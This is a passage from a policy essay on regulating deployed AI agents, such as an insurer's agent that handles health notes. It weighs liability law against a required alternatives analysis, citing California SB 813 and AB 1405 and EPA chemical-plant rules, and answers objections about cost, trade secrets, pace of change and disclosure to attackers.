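But liability would miss much of the harm that the insurer's agent could do. Product law mainly covers physical injury and damage to property, and a customer whose health notes leaked has usually suffered neither. It also applies to makers and sellers, whereas the insurer only uses the agent. The customer could sue the insurer for negligence, but would have to find out about the leak, trace it to the agent and show a loss. Settlements also keep the technical answers private, so other firms learn little from them.

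The two approaches can work together if the drafter settles how courts should treat an accepted analysis. An early version of California's SB 813 would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified its system, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) summarised as civil immunity. Under the final law, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it. The same rule would suit an alternatives analysis. A firm that compared its options honestly would have useful evidence, and one that filed a weak comparison could not rely on the reviewer's approval to avoid liability.

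### Objections

The cost would fall hardest on small deployers. EPA estimates that its 2026 proposal would save small private firms an average of $87,400 each over ten years, mostly by removing duties like these, although chemical plants are far more complicated than most AI deployments. The state would pay too, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the registry of auditors alone could cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. An access trigger exempts most small deployers, and shared test results would reduce the work for the rest. Some useful systems would still arrive later or not at all, and a drafter should admit that this is a loss to the people those systems would have helped.

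Firms will also say that the analysis contains trade secrets. The California laws handle this sensibly for auditors' documents. Auditors may black out trade secrets, but SB 813 requires them to describe what they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. The reviewer of an alternatives analysis should see everything. The public summary needs to include little that a competitor could use, since most of it concerns options the firm rejected.

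The objection that AI changes faster than any filing cycle is weaker against a clause about files and payments than against a list of models, because the insurer's one-file limit will be as useful with next year's model as with this year's. Only the capability comparison will date quickly, and deployers can rerun its tests. Reviews would also have to finish within weeks, because the objection would hold if they took as long as the European Commission's chemicals decisions.

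The last objection is that published details would help attackers. EPA considered this for chemical plants and knows of no data linking public information about hazards to more crime. It cites a study that found 84 intentional acts against chemical and petrochemical sites, but no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s. This evidence is less reassuring for AI, because attackers probe computer systems every day, from anywhere. A summary that disclosed an agent's payment limit or a weakness found in testing would help them. The public version should therefore state that a limit exists without giving the amount, and leave out weaknesses until the deployer has fixed them.
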